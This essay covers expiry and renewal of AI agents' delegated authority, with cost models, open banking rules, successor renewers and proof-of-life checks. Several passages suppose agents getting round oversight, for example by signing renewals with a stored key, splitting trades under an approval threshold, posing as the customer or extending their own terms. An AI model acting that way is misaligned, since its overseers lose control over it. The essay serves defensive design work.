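Proposals for AI agents differ on whether a person must do anything when the term ends. Cyber Daily's *Op-Ed* of August 2026 has the clearest requirement. It urges Australian organisations to give every AI agent in production an "authority lease", which lets the agent do a defined job for a defined period and expires unless a named human owner revalidates it.

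The lease names the human who answers for the agent and states a narrow purpose in ordinary language. It lists the systems and data the agent may use and the actions it may take. It also sets a fixed date for expiry or review and specifies the evidence for renewal, such as how many tasks the agent completed and how often people had to step in. Elena's lease for the rent payments could be very short. It would state that she is responsible and that the agent may send up to €900 a month to one landlord's account until 31 December. To renew it, she would check the bank statement and ask her brother whether anything has changed.

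Cyber Daily suggests a trial in which three agents each get a 30-day lease. Five days before a lease ends, the agent's owner answers four questions: whether the original purpose is still valid, whether the agent needs every permission it has, what exceptions or human interventions occurred, and what it would cost the business if the agent acted incorrectly tomorrow. The organisation then counts what changed, including the permissions it removed and the agents whose owner nobody could identify. The op-ed reports no results from such a trial. It relies on the plausible observation that office workers stop noticing an automated process once it has worked for a few weeks. An ordinary access review checks whether someone can justify an existing permission, whereas a lease removes the permission unless someone acts to keep it. Anyone who copies the list should leave out "or review", because if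 everybody ignores a review date, the agent keeps its permissions.

Delegation receipts enforce a similar limit with cryptography. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet standards body, describes how they work. The company that runs the agent shows the user its instructions to the agent, the permissions it wants and how long it wants them. The user signs this with a private key, and a public log records the signed receipt with a trusted timestamp. The agent may not begin until the log confirms the entry.

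Before each action, software checks whether the user has revoked the receipt, whether the signature is genuine, whether the time window is still open, and whether the receipt allows the action. An expired receipt fails, and the company cannot override the failure. An agent can pass part of its work to another agent under a smaller receipt, but that receipt's time window must fit inside the original one. (The draft had an end date of its own. Internet-Drafts last for six months at most, and this one was due to expire on 22 November 2026.)

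Nelson requires the user's key to sign a new top-level receipt at every renewal, but this doesn't guarantee that a living person takes part. If Elena keeps her key in a file on the computer where the agent runs, the agent may be able to sign for her. The draft recommends dedicated hardware for the key but does not require it. A renewal requirement should make that hardware compulsory, and the device should need a physical action from Elena each time.

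*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice of expiry more open. It extends OAuth 2.0, the system behind most "allow this app to use your calendar" buttons, with a delegation token that the user signs. The token points to the identities of the user and the agent, so that a shop or bank can verify who sent the agent and what it may do. It should also state when it stops being valid, "such as expiration time or revocation endpoints". A token that offers only a way to revoke it would meet this description and could last forever. South and colleagues also note that OAuth had a key requirement to let access continue while the user was absent. This lets an agent work while Elena is asleep, but it also means that a system built on OAuth will not detect her death unless someone adds a rule requiring it to.

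AgentBound is a framework for AI agents that work on a schedule with no person present. Two eBay researchers and an independent co-author describe it in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026). It combines a long authorisation with short ones. The owner signs a *standing delegation*, which fixes the agent's identity, the most it may do, how often it runs and a hard expiry date. The agent cannot use the standing delegation to pay for anything directly. At the start of each cycle, the software uses it to create a *task delegation*, which has narrower powers and lasts a short time. Elena might sign a standing delegation for a year, and the software would use it to create twelve task delegations, one for each month's rent.

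The monthly step runs without anyone's involvement because Elena's signature covers the year. When the year ends, the standing delegation expires and cannot be used to create a thirteenth task delegation. Kaul and colleagues do not say how long a standing delegation should last, though the same design would give almost no protection with a thirty-year term. They also do not say how the owner should replace the delegation, and they have not yet published test results.

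AgentBound also fetches the newest version of the owner's rules before each cycle, which the paper calls policy freshness. If Elena lowers the rent limit in May, the new limit automatically applies to the June payment. But after her death, the newest version will still be the last one she wrote, so the software will fetch it every month and treat it as current.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), proposes standing permissions for agents doing routine work that is easy to reverse. In higher-risk areas such as healthcare, access would last only as long as the immediate task, with human approval "where appropriate". All access would continue only while the agent maintained the required measures of trust, and a sudden fall in its reputation would automatically cancel its tokens.

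This protects against an agent that starts to behave badly, but not against the principal's death, which does not lower the agent's score. If an agent keeps paying Elena's rent on time for five years after she dies, it will have an excellent reputation. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives another reason not to substitute good performance for a person's decision. The test results and task histories used as evidence often come from the same session that would benefit from them. In the paper's model, such evidence can adjust an agent's powers below a fixed ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can move the ceiling. A mandate's end date should work the same way. The agent's record can help Elena decide whether to renew the mandate, but it should never extend the mandate by itself.

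Zhang and Zhang also propose that some changes should suspend a grant before its expiry date. The user's grant lists the kinds of change that leave it in force, such as a new skill or a move to a different phase of the task. Any other change suspends it before the next protected action, even if that action is small and within the agent's limits. Nelson's receipts can work similarly. A receipt stops working if the company changes its instructions to the agent, and a new version of the model may require a new authorisation. Over the twenty years of Elena's pledge, her provider will surely replace the model many times, and each replacement could prompt her to review the arrangement. She would still need an expiry date, because her death would not change the agent and so would not trigger any of these checks.

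Developers can also include renewal in a design and then fail to build it. *ERC-8370*, a proposal for agent mandates on the Ethereum blockchain, has a dead man's switch setting, meant to end a mandate unless someone renews it. In a discussion of the proposal, its developer admits that the published contract stores this setting but never reads it, and that the contract has no renewal function.

The delay arose because the design depends on a guarantee that powers can only shrink and an expiry date can never move later. A renewal function would break that guarantee. One solution is to leave the old mandate's end date unchanged and have the person sign a new mandate. This preserves the guarantee for each mandate and creates a separate record of every decision to continue.

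### Fresh keys on an old mandate

Suppose Elena signs an open-ended mandate for the rent in January 2027. Her bank gives the agent tokens that last one hour, which is good security practice, and the agent fetches a new one whenever the old one expires. Elena dies on 1 June 2030 and nobody tells the bank. On 1 June 2035 the agent is still working, and has fetched roughly 43,800 one-hour tokens since her death.

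A security auditor who checks the age of the agent's credentials will find nothing wrong, because they are all recent, even though the only human decision authorizing them is more than eight years old. Shortening the life of each token to five minutes would give the agent twelve times as many tokens, but its authority would not end any sooner.

Automatic refreshing is still useful because it lets credentials be short-lived, which limits the damage from a stolen key. A thief who copies a one-hour token can use it for at most an hour, provided he cannot fetch new ones. But only renewal by a person limits the damage from a stale mandate, so it is a mistake to treat short-lived credentials as a substitute.

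Every short credential must therefore trace back to a mandate that a person has renewed and that has not expired. This rule is stricter than the usual demand for accountability. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a human principal, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. But even a perfect trace could lead from a payment in 2035 to a genuine signature by Elena, who by then has been dead for five years. The trace therefore has to include a date, and the system has to refuse the payment if that date is too old.

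If a person last renewed the mandate at time *r* for a term of length *T*, the system that issues credentials should issue new ones only before *r* + *T* and never give one an expiry later than *r* + *T*. If it enforces only the first rule, a credential with lifetime *L* can last until almost *r* + *T* + *L*. For example, if Elena's mandate ends at midnight on 31 December, a one-hour token issued at 23:50 would work until 00:50, which hardly matters, but a 90-day token issued at the same moment would work until the end of March.

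With both tests in place, no credential can outlast Elena by more than the rest of her current term, however often the agent refreshes it. If her mandate has no term, *T* is unlimited and how long the tokens last makes no difference. The agent must also be unable to change *r*, so the record of renewals must be kept on a system it cannot write to.

Some existing tools already make credentials depend on a decision further up the chain of delegation. MiniScope, described by Zhou and Zhang, cancels an agent's session tokens when the user revokes the authorisation behind them. Extending this from revocation to expiry would be a small step. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes that the system evaluate the delegation at each request. It represents permissions as a network of links from users to agents to resources, and a link can carry a condition such as "expires in 10 seconds".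 If the condition fails, the link is ignored for that request. If the link from Elena to her agent expired, any request that depended on it would fail, including one from another agent further down the chain, and nobody would have to find and cancel old tokens. But every service has to consult the network each time, and Elena's bank is unlikely to consult a record kept by someone else. Until banks do so, it is more practical to apply the rule in the system that issues the tokens.

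Even then, the rule covers only actions that need a credential. The standing order that the agent set up in January doesn't need one, so it would continue after both the token and the mandate had ended. That may be lucky for the rent, but for the research pledge it could mean paying a project that closed years ago. Elena can deal with most of this in the mandate by forbidding the agent to arrange anything that runs past the mandate's end date. Many banks let a customer put a final payment date on a standing order, and the agent could set that date to the last month of the term.

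## Setting the length of the term

A short term ends a stale mandate sooner, but it also gives Elena more reviews to do and more deadlines she could miss. A small model, using only invented figures, illustrates this tradeoff.

### Weighing reviews against stale authority

Elena's investment mandate, for example, has a term of *T* years. Each review places a burden of *c* on her, mostly in time. She does 1/*T* reviews a year, so the annual burden is *c*/*T*.

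Let *h* be the rate at which the mandate goes stale, so that *h* = 0.1 means roughly a one in ten chance each year. Let *L* be the harm a stale mandate does per year. A mandate is about as likely to go stale early in a term as late, so on average it has half a term left to run when it does. The expected harm is therefore *h* × *L* × *T*/2 a year, and the total is:

cost per year = *c*/*T* + *hLT*/2

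A longer term makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest where the two effects cancel, which means setting its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *hL*/2, to zero. This gives:

best term = √(2*c*/(*hL*))

Suppose a review costs €50, *h* is 0.1, and a stale mandate loses €10,000 a year on unwanted trades. The best term is √(100/1,000), or 0.316 years (3.8 months). Elena's expected cost is then about €316 a year, half from reviews and half from stale mandates. A one-year term would cost her €550 a year, and a one-month term about €642.

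Because of the square root, rough guesses are good enough. If the true harm is four times what Elena assumed, the best term is half as long as the one she chose, and her term costs 25 percent more than the best one.

Maintenance engineers face a similar problem with machines that stay broken until the next inspection. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) weighs the cost of inspecting against the expected downtime before the next visit. If faults arrive at a low, constant rate, its formula for downtime reduces to the same *hT*/2 per year. Elena's reviews carry two further risks. She could miss a fault, while an inspector can usually see that a pump has stopped. The AI's authority could also end for good if she is in hospital the week a review is due, which would not happen to a machine whose inspector was away.

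### When Elena misses the date or misses the problem

Suppose a fifth of reviews end in an unwanted lapse, because Elena is ill or the reminder goes to an old address. Each lapse costs her €2,000 in unmanaged investments and an adviser's bill. If *q* is the chance of an unwanted lapse and *V* is its cost, each review now costs *c* + *qV*, or €50 + 0.2 × €2,000 = €450. The best term rises to √(900/1,000), or 0.95 years (11.4 months). The risk of a lapse now makes up nearly nine tenths of the cost of a review, so a quicker form would reduce that cost only slightly.

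A fifth is a plausible guess. British customers used to have to prove their identity to their bank every 90 days to keep an outside service connected. One trade association reported that services lost 20 to 40 percent of them at that point, according to Finextra's *FCA boosts Open Banking by removing 3-month re-authentication requirement*. Some of those customers were presumably happy to leave, and the association represented companies that wanted the rule changed.

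Elena may also renew a mandate that she would have ended if she had thought about it. Let *p* be the chance that a review catches a stale mandate. If *p* is 0.5, it takes two reviews on average. The first comes half a term after the mandate goes stale, and each further one takes another full term. In general the mandate stays stale for *T*/2 + (1/*p* − 1)*T*, which simplifies to *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). The full model is then:

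cost per year = (*c* + *qV*)/*T* + *hLT*(1/*p* − 1/2)

With *p* = 0.5, a stale mandate runs for one and a half terms on average, three times as long as with perfect reviews. The best term falls to √(450/1,500) ≈ 0.55 years, or 6.6 months, and the total cost is about €1,640 a year.

This result says that Elena should review more often because each review is less reliable. It holds only if reviewing more often leaves *p* unchanged, and it probably doesn't. People who get the same question every few weeks tend to stop reading it. Suppose Elena catches a stale mandate 80 percent of the time in a yearly review, and that halving the term halves this chance:

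| Term | Chance of catching a stale mandate | Cost of reviews per year | Harm from stale authority per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 80% | €450 | €750 | €1,200 |
| 6 months | 40% | €900 | €1,000 | €1,900 |
| 3 months | 20% | €1,800 | €1,125 | €2,925 |

In this example, quarterly reviews cost four times as much as yearly ones, and stale authority also does more harm under them. If *T* is the time between reviews and *p* is the chance that a review works, the average time between reviews that work is *T*/*p*. If *p* falls in proportion to *T*, that average stays the same however often Elena reviews. The halving is an assumption, and her attention might fall more slowly, but a designer should know how a shorter term would affect *p* before adopting one.

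The formula also treats each review as an independent chance to notice, which is optimistic. If Elena forgot at the March review that she had lost faith in the research project, she probably won't remember at the September review either.

### Death ends the term without anyone noticing

So far the model has treated all stale mandates alike. But if Elena dies, her mandate will always lapse at its end date, provided that nobody else can renew it in her name. A one-year mandate would outlast her by six months on average.

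An end date is much weaker protection against a change of mind. Elena is alive and can renew, so an unwanted mandate ends only if she stops to think about whether she still wants it. If she does that at half of her renewals, a mandate with a one-year term runs for an average of eighteen months after she changes her mind, with no maximum.

A mandate may or may not lapse when the person who granted it loses capacity. If a severe stroke leaves Elena unable to respond, the mandate lapses as it would after her death. But with early dementia she may still press "renew" every time, perhaps more readily than before.

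Splitting *h* in two shows how this affects the term. Suppose 0.02 of Elena's 0.1 is the risk of death or total incapacity, which every end date catches, and 0.08 is the risk that she changes her mind, which a review catches half the time. The yearly harm is then *LT*(0.02 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 1.5), or €1,300 × *T*, of which changes of mind cause €1,200 × *T*. The best term is 7.1 months.

If Elena approved every renewal without reading it, even a short term would not catch a change of mind. The end date would then matter only if she died or became totally incapacitated, and the best term would be √(900/200), or about 2.1 years. So a designer who expects people to approve renewals without reading them should choose a fairly long term or find a way to get them to read, rather than send more reminders.

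A frequent reconfirmation can show that Elena is alive, and a rarer full review can test whether she still wants the arrangement. Using both works only if missing a reconfirmation does little damage. A single tap might cost her €2 of time instead of €50, but if she still misses a fifth of the requests at €2,000 each, the average cost per request falls only from €450 to €402. A missed tap should therefore lead to a phone call or a pause in new trades before the authority lapses.

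### Terms that regulators have chosen

Open banking, which lets customers connect outside services to their bank accounts, has had such terms for several years. The rules mostly concern reading account data, which is less dangerous than moving money.

In the European Union, customers used to repeat the bank's full identity check every 90 days. FIN.'s *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023* (2022) reports that the EU lengthened this to 180 days. In Elena's model the best term depends on the square root of the costs, so doubling it makes sense only if a review costs four times as much as regulators had thought, or stale access does a quarter of the harm. There is no sign that regulators calculated this way. (Her own 6.6 months comes close to 180 days only by accident.)

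Britain's financial regulator kept the 90-day interval but replaced the repeated check at the bank with a reconfirmation that the customer gives directly to the outside service. OBIE, which then ran Britain's open banking standards, describes the change in *FCA publishes changes to 90-day reauthentication rules* (2021). The requirement applies when the service fetches data without the customer actively requesting it, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *The FCA sets out final rule changes to its strong customer authentication*, and one reconfirmation can cover several accounts.

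This distinction is sensible, since a customer who opens the app and asks for her balance is evidently still there. An AI agent mostly works without its principal present, so the 90-day limit would nearly always apply to it. But the distinction would fail if the agent could open the app for the customer and make the request look like hers.

Britain also has two separate time limits. OBIE's *New SCA (Art 10A and Art 36(6)) changes* says that customers reconfirm every 90 days "provided the consent has not expired". The consent can therefore have its own end date, which reconfirming would not change.

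The United States set the term at one year, at least on paper, in a rule on companies that collect people's financial data with their permission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finished the rule in October 2024. *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations* lets a company collect data for at most one year after the consumer's most recent authorisation. To continue, the company must obtain a new authorisation by the anniversary. If the consumer does not give one, the company must stop collecting data, and must stop using and keeping the data it already has unless it still reasonably needs them to provide the product the consumer asked for. According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, the company must also state the one-year limit in the disclosure that the consumer signs.

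The exception for data already collected resembles the standing order at Elena's bank, since something the agent obtained during the term can remain in use after it ends. The rule also does little to govern an agent that spends money. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* explains that banks would have to share the information needed to start a payment, but other rules govern the payment itself.

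Companies do not yet have to obey the one-year limit. On 29 October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky delayed the rule's compliance dates until the CFPB finishes reconsidering it. The court found that the banks challenging the rule were likely to win on several claims, according to Orrick's *District court halts CFPB from enforcing Section 1033 rule* (2025). An appeals court paused the litigation on 30 March 2026, according to Orrick's *Sixth Circuit pauses appeals challenging CFPB's open banking rule pending rulemaking* (2026).

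By early August 2026 the CFPB had sent a replacement proposal to the White House for review without publishing its contents. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) predicts that the duties on outside companies will survive in some form but does not say whether the one-year limit will. The CFPB is also reconsidering who may count as a consumer's authorised representative, and its decision could matter a good deal to anyone who wants an AI agent to collect the data.

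### Grading terms by risk

These rules give everyone the same term. Elena's mandates differ too much for that.

For example, her brother's rent is €900 a month. There is, say, a 3 percent chance each year that the payments should stop, perhaps because he moves, and €10,800 a year would then be wasted if they continued. A review costs €20, since she only has to check a bank statement and phone him, and it always catches the problem. But he could lose his flat if the authority lapsed when she didn't want it to, so she counts an unwanted lapse as a €5,000 loss. If a fifth of reviews end in an unwanted lapse, the average review costs €1,020, and the best term is two and a half years.

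If the rent continued for a few months after a missed review date while somebody tried to reach Elena, the missed review might cost only €200. Each review would then cost €60, and the best term would be about seven months. Continuing the payments for a while therefore lets Elena review them much more often. Short terms that end abruptly are the worst choice for payments that somebody depends on.

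The length of the term should depend on the agent's powers as well as its purpose. An agent that can add new payees can do more damage in a week than one that can only read Elena's statements can do in a year. She could put the power to add payees in a separate mandate with a one-month term and let the ordinary trading powers run for longer. If one mandate covered both, its term would be either needlessly short for trading or dangerously long for adding payees.

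Grading does not require a figure for harm. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) sets each inspection date so that the chance of a failure before it stays below a limit, *Q*. According to the paper, fixed intervals cause unnecessary and expensive inspections. At a constant failure rate *h*, the longest term that respects the limit is −ln(1 − *Q*)/*h*. For *h* = 0.1, a 5 percent limit gives Elena a term of about six months, and a 1 percent limit about five weeks. She could use the stricter limit for adding payees. However, the rule does not account for the burden of reviews, so a very low limit could require more of them than she can handle.

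A review's findings can also set the length of the next term. In *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024), an inspector who finds no deterioration schedules the next visit after the standard interval, 3,000 hours in the paper's example. If there is some damage, the model calculates a new date at least 1,000 hours away. If the damage has passed a set threshold, the inspector replaces the system before it fails. Elena could likewise renew for the usual term if she finds no problems, choose a shorter term if she finds a payment she cannot explain, and write a new mandate if the old one's purpose has drifted. A minimum gap between reviews would keep one bad review from leading to daily reviews.

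A clean record should not lengthen the term indefinitely, because Elena is getting older and her yearly risk of dying will be several times higher at 91 than at 71. If that risk rises from 0.02 to 0.15 in the split model, the best term falls from 7.1 months to 5.8. The change is modest because an end date deals with death efficiently.

### Reviews before the end date

Some changes are visible when they happen, and waiting half a term to review them is wasteful. If an event triggers a review immediately, the scheduled reviews have less to catch. If triggers caught half of Elena's changes of mind immediately, the best scheduled term would rise from 7.1 months to 9.6.

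If every new model version triggered a review and Elena's provider changed the model six times a year, the six extra reviews would cost €2,700 at €450 each, far more than the whole 6.6-month arrangement. She would also soon stop reading them. It would be better to run each new version on a set of her past decisions and ask her only if its choices differ in ways that matter, or if it can do things the old one could not. Until she answers, the old version could continue with the rent while new trades wait.

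Large transactions need a trigger for a different reason. In the model, harm builds up steadily at €10,000 a year, but an agent could lose half of Elena's savings in one afternoon, and no practical term protects against that. Requiring her approval for any trade above €50,000 would help, as long as the system also adds up smaller trades. Otherwise the agent could make ten trades of €49,000 without asking. Keeping that total is hard when an agent works through several tools and sub-agents. Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main unsolved gaps in agent authorisation.

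Only a full review should restart the term, not the approval of one large trade. A user who approves a trade has considered only that trade, perhaps in a hurry, and not whether to keep the agent at all. If every approval moved the end date, a busy agent would hardly ever reach it, and an agent could extend its own term by asking for approval more often.

A change of purpose is the hardest trigger to automate because somebody has to notice it. The research project might merge with another or drop the disease that Elena cared about. The agent may well learn of this first, from a newsletter in her inbox, and might reasonably judge that it makes no difference. Elena can leave less to the agent's judgement by defining the purpose with facts that someone else can check, such as the host university and the disease under study. The project would confirm these facts before each yearly instalment,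 and if any had changed, no money would go out until Elena approved it.

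## Deciding who may renew and checking that they are alive and capable

Elena is the obvious person to renew her own mandates, because the money is hers and she knows best whether she still wants to fund the research project. But the end date is there partly in case she dies or becomes incapacitated, and if nobody else can renew, the payments for her brother's rent will then stop on that date. She can avoid this by naming other renewers in the mandate, though each could fail her in a different way.

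### A niece, a guardian, a court or several people together

Elena could name a successor in advance, such as her niece, who knows the family and is easy to reach. But the niece may also inherit whatever the research project doesn't receive, which would give her a reason to let the pledge lapse. She could do this just by missing the renewal date, without lying to anyone.

A guardian has legal authority to decide for an adult who can no longer do so. *Erwachsenenschutzrecht* (2026), a guide from Austria's justice ministry, lists four kinds of legal representative for such adults: the holder of an advance power of attorney, someone the person chooses after their capacity has declined, a close relative, and someone a court appoints. Under *§ 246 ABGB Änderung, Übertragung und Beendigung*, a section of Austria's civil code available on the legal database JUSLINE, a relative's authority ends after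 three years unless someone registers it again. A court appointee's authority ends within five years unless the court renews it.

A guardian should not be able to extend an agent's mandate beyond the end of the guardian's own authority. Otherwise, a guardian whose powers end in March could keep the agent working until December.

A court does not stand to inherit from Elena, but it is slow and expensive and knows little about her. It can also miss a deadline. In an Austrian case on JUSLINE, the court overlooked that a guardianship was due to end on 22 July 2023 and did not start renewal proceedings in time.

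Several people could renew jointly. Suppose each signer independently has a 20 percent chance of missing the date and a 10 percent chance of signing because someone has pressured or deceived them. With a single signer, these are the chances of an unwanted lapse and a bad renewal. Requiring two people to both sign cuts the chance of a bad renewal to 1 percent but raises the chance of a lapse to 36 percent. Requiring any two of three people to sign gives about a 3 percent chance of a bad renewal and a 10 percent chance of a lapse, both lower than with a single signer.

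These figures apply only if the three people act independently. But a niece and her father talk to each other, and one misleading summary from the agent could sway all three. Elena would do better to choose people who don't all depend on the same source, perhaps her niece, an old colleague and her accountant. She could renew alone while she is well, and any two of them could renew if she became unable to.

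### Renewing for someone who has died

If successors can renew the agent's authority after Elena's death, her brother can keep his flat. The agent already knows the landlord, the amount and the account. A successor can also notice that the research project has closed or that the brother has moved, and correct the agent.

Successors may renew out of loyalty, or because it is easier than making a decision, and then name successors of their own. A mandate that Elena wrote in 2027 could still direct money in 2127. Hu and Fangting ask what would remain of an owner's original purpose after several generations of heirs and model upgrades. The rule against perpetuities guards against the same danger.

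How serious this is depends on what the successor may change. Max Brod was free to refuse when his friend Franz Kafka told him to burn his manuscripts, and *The Trial* survives as a result. If Elena's niece can rewrite the agent's instructions or dismiss it without losing anything, renewing it is her own decision. Elena is still in charge if her niece can only accept the instructions as they stand, or if she forfeits her inheritance by refusing.

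A reasonable compromise is to let a successor renew on Elena's terms once, for about as long as it takes to settle the estate. The money legally belongs to the estate during that time, so the estate's administrator would have to agree. After that, anyone who wants the agent to continue should give it a new mandate over their own money, which would also give the agent a living principal again. Hu and Fangting leave open what happens to an agent that no heir will accept, but under a renewal requirement its mandate lapses.

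### Why the agent cannot renew its own mandate

If the agent renewed its own mandate, as American presidents renew their own emergency powers, the renewal would show only that the agent was still running.

Letting the agent decide whether to renew its own authority is a problem even if the agent is honest. Suppose it has read ten years of Elena's email and concludes that she would want to keep funding the project. It may be right, but a review is most useful when the agent's understanding of her is out of date, and the agent would rely on that same understanding when deciding whether to renew.

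The ban should therefore also cover any other agent, the company that earns fees from this agent, and anyone this agent hires or pays. The agent also should not be able to add names to the list of renewers. It can still remind Elena of the renewal date and collect the bank statements she needs.

### Why it is easier to prove life than death

Elena's bank can check that she is alive by sending a long random number to a signing device that she keeps at home. She presses a button and the device signs the number. Nobody could have predicted the number, so she cannot have signed renewals for later years in advance. If nobody else can use the device, she must have been alive after the bank sent the number.

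No such test exists for death. Someone else has to report it, and that person may be mistaken, not know, or have a reason to lie. In 2010 officials in Tokyo tried to visit Sogen Kato, who was on record as the city's oldest man at 111. He had been dead for about thirty years, and his family had been collecting pension money. Lal Bihari, a farmer in Uttar Pradesh, was alive when officials registered him as dead in the 1970s so that relatives could take his land. He needed almost two decades to get the record corrected.

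Botao Amber Hu and Iris Long try to design around both problems in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, one of two speculative studies that Hu published with co-authors in August 2026. In their design, an AI agent starts when a person dies and carries out her will indefinitely. The system therefore has to establish that she has died. Hu and Long remark that a living person can show that she is alive, but her death can only be reported by others.

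Anyone may claim that the person is dead, but must put down a deposit. Evidence then comes from official registries, witnesses named in her will, and her own silence, which counts for more the longer it lasts. Other people have a limited time to challenge the claim, and less time when the evidence is stronger. Any authenticated sign of life from her defeats the claim, whatever the evidence, and the claimant loses the deposit. A guardian can also suspend the process if she is alive but incapacitated.

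Hu and Long built a website where visitors draft and rehearse such wills, but it never activates one, so their rules have not been tested on a real death or fraud. They acknowledge that the system would eventually declare some missing people dead who are still alive, and that money payable on a death gives somebody a reason to want that death. The veto is also weak because a thief who holds the dead person's key, or an agent that can use it, could go on producing signs of life.

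An end date avoids most of these disputes because it needs no proof of death. A death claim would still be useful for ending the mandate early or letting Elena's niece take over. The bank could use Hu and Long's veto by writing to Elena before it acts on the claim and dropping it if she answers from her own device.

### What pension offices ask for

Pension offices have long asked people to prove that they are alive. Britain sends life certificates to some state pensioners abroad, who must have a witness sign the form. Payments may stop if they don't return it. India asks retired government employees for a certificate every year. Since 2014 they have been able to provide it digitally, with a fingerprint or iris scan checked against Aadhaar, the national identity database.

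Fingerprints wear down with age and manual work, so scanners fail for some of the people who most need their pensions. India added face recognition in 2021, which helps those who have a suitable phone or a relative with one. Biometric checks also carry a privacy risk, because the system holds or consults a record of the pensioner's body that she cannot change if someone steals it. A signed paper form exposes much less, though it is easier to forge and harder for a bedridden person to use. A renewal system for AI agents should offer at least one route that needs no smartphone or biometric scan, such as a visit from a notary.

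A life certificate would not be enough to renew Elena's mandates. A pension office can safely assume that a living pensioner wants her pension, but Elena may be alive and have lost interest in the research project.

### Checking that the renewer is a real person

AI systems can now produce convincing faces, voices and documents, so a bank that receives a renewal online also needs to know that a human sent it. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and others proposed *personhood credentials* for this purpose. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. She can then prove to a website that she has the credential without giving her name. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so the websites and the issuer cannot combine their records to track her across websites.

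This privacy is valuable on a social network but less useful for renewing a mandate. Elena's bank has to know that the renewer is Elena or someone on her list, and an anonymous proof that a human pressed the button would not show that. The credential would have to accompany a signature that identifies the renewer. The credential would also need to be recent, since one issued in 2027 does not show that its holder is alive in 2035.

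Issuing the credentials raises its own privacy problems. World, the best-known private scheme, photographs people's irises to stop anyone registering twice. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting this data in Spain. A scheme based on government documents would exclude people who have none. With a single issuer, one clerical mistake could shut someone out of every service that requires the credential, which is a good reason to have several.

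Hu and Fangting describe an extreme version of the idea in Hu's other study of August 2026, a fictional technical standard dated 2035. It requires every AI agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. When the owner dies, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

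Hu and Fangting then attacked their own design in a game played with the help of language models. Attackers could have a living owner declared dead and take her agents, or hide a real death so that the agents kept running for whoever held her keys. Hu and Fangting responded by adding more witnesses, waiting periods and a right for the supposedly dead owner to object. Each fix again required a notary, a registrar or a court, which blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. They conclude that the requirement for a human owner is only as strong as the check that the owner is a real person.

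The game shows how the design could fail, but not how often it would. Elena is also in a better position than the owners in the story, because her bank has a branch. A clerk who has met her, or a notary who checks her passport in person, is harder to fool than an online form. In-person checks cost more and suit a yearly renewal better than a monthly one.

### Alive but unable to decide

The Decentralized Identity Foundation proposes that systems record how far a principal can still take part in decisions about her agent. It distinguishes five states:

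| State of the principal | What it means | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | She is present, coherent and reachable | Follow her current instructions and accept new ones |
| Temporarily unavailable | She is away for an expected, limited time | Continue under her earlier instructions |
| Impaired | She is present but cannot fully confirm or update her wishes | Do only what she authorised in advance for this state, while new instructions wait |
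| Unresponsive | Nobody can reach her | Act under the person she designated, who takes over her authority |
| Permanently incapacitated | A qualified person has determined that she will not recover | Act under the designated person, guided by her original wishes |

The scale clearly improves on a system that treats every principal as normal until someone revokes the agent's authority. But it has no state for death, and a principal acting under threat would look normal.

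The impaired state is the hardest to get right. The Foundation would not accept new instructions from Elena in this state as authoritative, but Austrian law is more permissive. According to the Bundesministerium für Justiz, an adult with a legal representative does not automatically lose her legal capacity, and can still make a valid contract without the representative's consent if she is capable of the decision. She can end or object to most kinds of representation just by making it known that she no longer wants it, and under JUSLINE's text of the civil code she cannot give up this right.

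If Elena is impaired, it should therefore be easier for her to stop her agent than to renew it. Renewing the agent or giving it more power should require that she understands what she is agreeing to. If she shakes her head when asked whether the agent should keep trading, it should at least pause until somebody has spoken to her properly.

### Appointing a deputy or suspending the deadline

Elena can prepare for incapacity by giving someone she trusts, such as her niece, a durable power of attorney. Many American states follow the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, which makes a power of attorney durable unless the document provides otherwise. The power normally takes effect at once, but Elena can instead write a "springing" power, which starts only when she becomes incapacitated. This keeps her niece out of her affairs while she is well, but the niece may then spend weeks getting a doctor's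 certificate before the bank accepts her authority.

Under the uniform act, the holder of a power of attorney needs express permission to make gifts or to delegate authority to someone else. Elena's payments to her brother and the research project are arguably gifts, and renewing an AI agent's mandate may count as delegation, so a general power "to manage my finances" might not allow her niece to renew the payments or the mandate. Elena should state in the power of attorney that her niece may renew the agent's mandates, and whether her niece may also change them. The power ends when Elena dies.

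In Austria, people can use an advance directive to refuse particular medical treatments in case they later cannot speak for themselves. Under *§ 7 PatVG Erneuerung*, published by JUSLINE, a binding directive stops being binding after eight years, or a shorter term chosen by the patient, unless she renews it. The limit was five years until 2019. But the directive remains binding for as long as the patient lacks the capacity to renew it.

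*Ratgeber Patientenverfügung*, an Austrian guide for patients by Hofmann-Bichler, Kräftner and colleagues, explains that only the patient can make a directive, even if she has given someone else a power of attorney. To renew it, she has to talk to a doctor again but does not need fresh legal advice. If she lets it expire while she is still capable, doctors must still treat it as evidence of her wishes, and it counts for more the more recently and the more often she renewed it.

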